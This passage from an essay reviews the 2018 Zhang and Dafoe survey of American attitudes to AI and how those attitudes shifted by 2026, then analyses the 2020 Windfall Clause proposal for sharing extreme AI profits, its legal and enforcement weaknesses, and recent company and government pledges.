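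Only the message about the risks of a race had a detectable effect, and only on views about military investment. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement by 27%, but that figure is the relative fall in the average score, which dropped by about 0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. A relative change also means little on a scale where zero is the neutral answer. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the fall would be about 6%.

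The quotations may explain why this message worked and the Hawking version did not, since both included the same paragraph about accidents and escalation. Musk blames the danger on competition between nations, a direct argument against military investment, while Hawking discusses AI in general and ends hopefully. The nationalist message may have failed because everyone had already read about an arms race. Chance could also explain the results, since one clear effect among six comparisons is weak evidence.

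Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Zhang thought people did not see the trade-off between arming and cooperating. But they may have seen it and still wanted both, as governments often do when they build weapons while negotiating limits on them.

In a separate experiment, half the respondents rated American AI research and the other half rated Chinese research. About 46% rated the American research above average or best in the world, and 53% rated the Chinese research that highly. Zhang and Dafoe contrasted these ratings with Ding's estimate that China had half of America's capability, and warned that exaggerating China's strength could worsen tensions.

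### Jobs and automation

Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Zhang and Dafoe updated the question to ask about "automation and AI". About 27% agreed and 49% disagreed. Agreement had fallen by 12 points since 2003, but disagreement was close to its historical level. The share answering "don't know" had risen by 18 points.

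This looks more like uncertainty than growing pessimism, and some of the uncertainty may come from the survey method. The older surveys were conducted by telephone, and some studies find that people choose "don't know" more often online. AI is also a broader and less familiar subject than factory automation.

Other versions of the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years, but the answers did not differ significantly. If people expected machines to take over more and more work, they should have been more pessimistic about longer periods. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents might expect disruption at first and then adjustment. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the dates, since each saw only one version.

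### High-level machine intelligence

The survey's most quoted forecast is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today. They told respondents to ignore jobs that law or culture reserves for people, such as jury service.

Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Respondents could not answer 54% themselves, because they chose from bands of probability, which the analysis converted to single values such as 50% or 70%. The 54% is the average answer, which they assigned to the 13% who did not know, and the median falls among those people. Excluding them lowers the median only slightly, to 50%, but "even odds within ten years" describes the result better than the more precise-looking 54%.

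Both numbers are far higher than the one AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey. Combined by the same method, the public's forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2026 and the researchers' gave a 50% chance by 2061. The researchers were asked about more capable AI, machines that outperform all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap, and cited a pilot in which the public was again more optimistic than experts. But the definition they print for the pilot refers to the intelligence of "an average human being", so the pilot does not rule out that explanation.

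Zhang also wondered whether the public understood what AI research involves, but that explanation is less convincing now. Although 2026 is almost over and no machine meets the survey's definition, progress since 2018 has been much faster than one would expect from a median forecast of 2061.

People were less keen on these machines than on AI in general. About 31% supported developing them and 27% were opposed. Asked about the long-run effect on humanity, just under 27% expected benefit and 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The researchers had given a similar outcome an average probability of 9%, but that isn't directly comparable with the 12%, which is the share of people who thought the worst outcome was the most likely.

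### Press coverage and criticism

Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review all featured the Zhang and Dafoe report. The MIT Technology Review story, Hao's (2019) *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, had a subheading saying the public thought AI likely to do more harm than good. That was wrong about AI in general, which more people supported than opposed, but the passage of the story that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduced correctly limited the finding to high-level machine intelligence. "Regulate" in the headline also goes further than the survey question, which was about careful management. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* similarly lists the survey's findings on privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks as evidence of support for regulation.

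Dafoe told MIT Technology Review that there was no consensus in favour of advanced AI and that its development could come to seem illegitimate or provoke a backlash (reposted in Slashdot, 2019).

Some people in technology policy objected to talk of this kind. Castro argued in *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic* that a stream of alarming articles and reports had frightened Americans and could cause the country to lose its lead over China. He did not name the Oxford survey. Neither that survey nor his own poll shows much sign of panic. AI came low among the global risks in the Oxford survey, and in Castro's poll 36% agreed that innovations like AI and robotics would make the world a better place, 31% disagreed and the rest took no side.

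A more serious problem is that many respondents probably had no settled view. The share who were neutral or did not know was 38% on developing AI and 41% on high-level machine intelligence. Most people had presumably never heard of value alignment before they read a paragraph about it and rated its importance. Such views can change quickly. Zhang's Brookings article *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* cites polling in which opposition to facial recognition software rose by 16 points between 2018 and 2019.

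Zhang and Dafoe had themselves called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". The 41% and 31% figures depend on how many people happened to pick the neutral answer. The gaps between rich and poor, and between graduates and others, are more reliable because they are large and do not depend on the number of neutral answers.

In *Public Opinion Toward AI*, a later chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Zhang notes that companies, think tanks and governments had done much of the polling, and calls for research on how experience with AI changes attitudes. Researchers now have far more data. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for GovAI by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, drew on a database of more than 200 studies from 2014 to 2023.

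### American opinion since 2018

The best evidence of change comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results:

| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
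| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. Question wording could explain part of the trend. As Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". But concern hardly changed from 2021 to 2022, and the 14-point jump the following year is probably too large for a change in wording to explain.

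These figures are harder to compare with 2018. People can be concerned about AI and still support its development, so Pew's 52% does not contradict the 22% who opposed it in the Oxford survey. Results also depend on the answers offered. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University that offered no middle answer, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on life and work and 23% a negative one. When Gallup offered a middle answer in 2026, only 9% chose the positive option.

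Roser dealt with this by comparing five recent surveys that ask different questions, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center and Ipsos. All five found more negative than positive views. In Quinnipiac's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. He left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong, a rule that would also have excluded the 2018 survey. Still, opinion has fairly clearly become more negative since then. Zhang and Dafoe found nearly two supporters of AI for every opponent, even if their friendly list of examples helped. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes Americans and Britons as more concerned than optimistic overall.

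The political pattern seems to have reversed. In 2018 Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, after controlling for other characteristics. In Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Younger adults were among AI's supporters in 2018, but Park reports that their concern has kept rising, along with worry about jobs. People who expected a net loss of jobs already outnumbered the optimists in 2018. Pessimism about jobs is also common in other countries, as Lippert (2026) found in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, a Pew survey of 37 countries.

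Fear of extinction may have grown since 2018, but later polls are hard to compare with that year's survey. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, whereas 12% chose the extinction answer in 2018. But people can be concerned about a possibility without expecting it. In an Ipsos poll from October 2026, which asked a question closer in form to the 2018 one, 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", compared with 12% and 5% for high-level machine intelligence in 2018.

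A cleaner comparison would require pollsters to reuse the original questions. AI Impacts lists a later GovAI survey of the American and European publics, but Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos, whose polls are behind most of the recent headlines, wrote their own questions. Zhang and Dafoe published their full questionnaire, so any pollster could repeat the 2018 question about developing AI with the same definition and 14 examples.

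## 2020: The Windfall Clause, a promise to share extreme profits

The machines Zhang and Dafoe asked about, which would do almost all paid work better than people, could make their owner richer than any company in history. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract, well in advance, to donate part of the profits. Bostrom had already mentioned a windfall clause in *Superintelligence*, as a reader of O'Keefe's launch post, *FHI Report* (2020), pointed out. In Bostrom's version, shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would share the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues drew up a gentler schedule and made a legal case for signing the clause.

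### The Windfall Function

What a signatory owes depends on its annual profit before tax, measured as a share of gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Part of profit, as a share of GWP | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The main example is set in 2060, for which the OECD projects a GWP of $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A signatory that earned $5 trillion would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under a tenth of the profit.

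Because the higher rates apply only to profit above each threshold, a firm always gains by earning more. The 1% bracket also has a legal purpose, since a firm that has made small payments for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

### Signing before getting rich

An early promise costs a firm little, and the benefits begin at once. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the possible value of a good name in hiring with a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. They also thought governments would be less likely to tax such firms heavily or seize their assets. They considered the project urgent because the promise becomes expensive once a firm can see a windfall coming.

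Company law could be an obstacle, because directors must act in the company's best interests and a shareholder might object to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts allow "reasonable" donations. To judge what is reasonable, the courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for donations, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide, and a payment under the clause could exceed that limit.

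O'Keefe and colleagues answered that courts should judge directors' decisions by their expected cost at the time. They compared the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and by 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. O'Keefe and colleagues added that a shareholder would normally have only about three years from the signing to sue.

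The argument depends on the expected cost being small. It is persuasive for a firm with only a distant prospect of extreme profits, though no court has ruled on a contract like this.

### Checking the $649 million estimate

To estimate that cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, and arrived at $649 million. That was about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

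The formula contains a mistake. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay, but O'Keefe and colleagues multiplied by 0.9, which is equivalent to a rate of about 11.1% and makes a large difference over 41 years.

| Method | Cost today if the windfall is certain | Cost with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by 0.9 a year | $64.9 billion | $649 million |
| Dividing by 1.1 a year | $107.9 billion | $1.08 billion |

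The corrected figure is 2.6 times Gilead's donations, but a large technology company could still afford it. The assumed 1% chance matters more than the error, since a firm with a 10% chance would face an expected cost of $10.8 billion.

### Who would receive the money

An appendix to the report sketches three ways to distribute the payments:

- **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund:** experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country.
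- **Windfall Trust:** every living person would be an equal beneficiary of a trust, which could pay out money or invest it for later generations.
- **AI for Good Fund:** an oversight body would finance teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure.

The Windfall Trust is the easiest to explain, but it would spread the money thinly. Shared equally among ten billion people, $488 billion a year comes to about $49 each. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the clause could serve as "unemployability insurance", but $49 would not replace anyone's wages. The same total could do much more if it went only to people in extreme poverty, or to a limited group of displaced workers.

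### Loopholes and enforcement

A signatory might try to avoid its obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends or selling its AI to a firm that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the contract could cover all subsidiaries, that Delaware law requires a company to account for its debts before paying dividends, and that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit. The last reply is the weakest, because a firm that sold its technology early, before anyone recognized its value, might receive too little to reach the 20% bracket.

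In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, argued that English courts would offer little help in such a case. They award damages for a lost chance only if it was more than "remote speculation", and a judge might decide that a future windfall was too speculative. They also would not usually undo a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith. Breaking the contract would therefore often be cheaper for the firm than paying its share, because it might end up paying little or nothing.

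Bridge suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages. He also suggested promising shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to enforce the delivery of something unique. He did not think these changes would fully solve the problem. The problem is less serious once the profits appear in a company's accounts, because the amount due can then be calculated.

In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike worried about the sums at stake. He imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. That is a million times a generous $10 million budget for drafting the clause. He compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who had very little money and outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

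Leike's numbers fit Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling better than the brackets above. The International Monetary Fund estimates world output at about $117 trillion for 2025, so the firm would owe roughly $2 trillion. The ratio would still be 200,000 to one. But a distributor with a legal claim to $2 trillion could probably raise plenty of money to pursue it, and, as one reader replied to Leike, extra spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns.

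O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a firm this powerful might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested giving distributors a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court, but admitted that a single contract cannot secure the rule of law.

### Investors, taxes and control

Investors may prefer a firm that hasn't signed the clause, because it will keep all its profits. The most public-spirited firms would then find it harder to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern and proposed paying distributors in shares that rank below those of new investors.

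Larks, a commenter on the launch post who had worked as an equity analyst, doubted that this would help. If the clause covered only the shares that existed at signing, a startup could issue new ones until the clause applied to about 1% of the company. If it covered all shares, new investors would bear the cost after all. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to create very low-ranking shares at signing and hold them in trust.

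Larks also calculated that a 20% return on an investment would shrink to 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the clause. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the clause's 20% rate, the same investment would return 11%. O'Keefe agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss.

The comparison with taxation needs particular care because OpenAI funded the report and O'Keefe had a post there. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that elected governments have more legitimacy and stronger enforcement powers. They preferred the clause in some circumstances because a campaign would have to persuade only a few firms, and because national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. The second reason is stronger, since a country without a leading AI company might get nothing from another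 country's tax.

They also wrote that the clause was not a substitute for taxation, but they listed a lower risk of taxation among its benefits to firms. When Larks objected, O'Keefe explained that the clause could not legally prevent a tax but would probably make one less likely. Making a tax less likely costs the public money if the tax would have raised more than the clause. In the 2060 example, the firm gives up 9.8% of its profits, less than half the 21% federal rate that American companies already pay.

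The clause distributes money but leaves control of the technology with the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that they had set aside the question of control, and the shares they proposed giving to distributors would carry no votes.

### Could the clause make AI development safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether sharing windfall profits would also make firms less reckless in a race to build advanced AI.

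In their model, each firm has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The probability of a disaster is then 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. "Enmity", *e*, measures how bad a firm considers losing to a rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The higher the enmity, the more safety firms give up to win.

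The clause makes the winner donate a share *τ* of the prize. Firms dislike the donations to a degree *d*, measured on the same scale as enmity. Everyone now has less to lose by coming second, and enmity falls to

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

In one example, two firms know each other's capabilities during the race, *e* is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%. If both firms have pledged the entire prize, neither has a reason to skimp on safety and the risk falls to zero. Each firm's expected payoff changes from 0.58 to 1 − *d*, so signing is worthwhile if *d* is below about 0.42. That limit is higher in more dangerous races, so firms have more reason to sign.

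The illustrative schedule is much weaker than a pledge to share all profits. A firm with profits of 10% of GWP would owe about 18% of them. With *τ* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.3, the risk of disaster in the model falls only from 23% to 20%. The safety benefit therefore requires a far harsher clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

It also requires every competitor to sign, because Bova and colleagues assume the promise takes effect only if all do. O'Keefe had warned a commenter that this kind of agreement, in which rival firms protect one another's shareholders, might raise antitrust problems.

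### Sharing ownership earlier

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, think the clause would take effect too late. They argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that by the time a company earns 1% of world output, it may be powerful enough to ignore its promise. Governments might also act before a company gets that big. The United States, for example, broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output.

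They prefer "predistribution", which means spreading skills, computing power and ownership before wealth becomes concentrated. They also understate how much a firm would donate under the clause. They say a firm with profits of 10% of GWP would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but it would donate about 1.81% of GWP, or 18% of its profits. This error doesn't affect their argument about timing.

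A later essay, Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, suggests a national fund that holds shares in AI companies. The companies could contribute these shares in return for using publicly funded research. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar fund but expected boards to resist it, since companies would start paying immediately, whereas a promise to pay in the distant future costs little. Both sides have a point, because the features that make the clause easy to sign also make it easier to abandon.

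### Pledges and public funds in 2026

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti describes taking the idea "off the shelf" and combining it with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use.

O'Keefe and colleagues cited the closest precedent for the clause, OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a social good as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control and received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right resembles a variant in the 2020 report in which a nonprofit would receive new shares once a firm became extremely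 valuable.

The Windfall Trust, now a nonprofit, still carries the name of the second distribution scheme. In an early talk, *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova described it as a body that would receive money from the clause and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. The organization now works more broadly on what Cheng, in *Windfall Trust*, calls the "AI economic transition". Its Policy Atlas covers ideas such as worker retraining, and Yelizarova still argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*.

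Companies have begun to offer shares instead of a part of future profits. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. At the valuation of close to $1 trillion that investors gave the company earlier in the year, the stake would be worth about $50 billion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, a firm would need a profit of about $1.37 trillion to owe that much in one year.

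But the pledge is much vaguer than the clause. Anthropic has not said who will benefit or how it will govern the fund. It chose a form of company that faces fewer spending and disclosure rules than a foundation. An accounting professor told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more an intention than an act.

Other proposals involve the government. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) lists a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to tax the largest AI firms in stock, a reported discussion of a 5% government stake in OpenAI, and Elon Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child. President Trump has hinted at a public "contribution" from AI firms but given few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution'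 from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

These plans share the clause's aim, and most would take effect sooner. But the Sanders bill, the government stake and Musk's gift are all American, which leaves the rest of the world in the position O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### What technology companies would owe now

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the report, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of gross world product (GWP). They put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06%. That figure is probably after tax, since Apple reported about $73 billion before tax that year, or 0.08% of GWP.

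With world output at $117 trillion, payments would start at a profit of $117 billion. Four technology companies reported profits above that level in the financial years below.

| Company | Financial year ending | Profit before tax | Share of world output | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $159 billion | 0.14% | $420 million |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% | $240 million |
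| Apple | September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $160 million |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.11% | $70 million |

Microsoft is so close to the threshold for paying that a slightly higher estimate of world output would exempt it, and Alphabet's profit includes large paper gains on investments in other companies. The payments are tiny for firms of this size. The report defines a windfall as an annual profit of 1% of world output, or $1.17 trillion, which is more than seven times Alphabet's profit.

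The expected cost of signing has grown much faster than these payments. Suppose a firm today has a 1% chance of earning 2% of world output every year from 2036, and that world output stays at its 2025 level. If the firm did earn that much, it would owe about $245 billion a year. The expected cost of signing, discounted at 10%, is about $10 billion. That is nearly ten times the corrected estimate for 2019, mainly because the windfall is 10 years away instead of 41. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is about $104 billion.

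The original legal argument is now much weaker for a leading firm that takes its own prospects seriously, because directors at Alphabet or Microsoft could hardly call $104 billion a minor expense. This matters less at Anthropic and OpenAI, because directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to give money away. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes both companies, and Google DeepMind, as saying that they exist to benefit humanity. Anthropic's pledge, worth about $50 billion at its valuation earlier in 2026, suggests that a company may accept a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though Anthropic has asked its stockholders to approve the plan and has not committed to a payment schedule.
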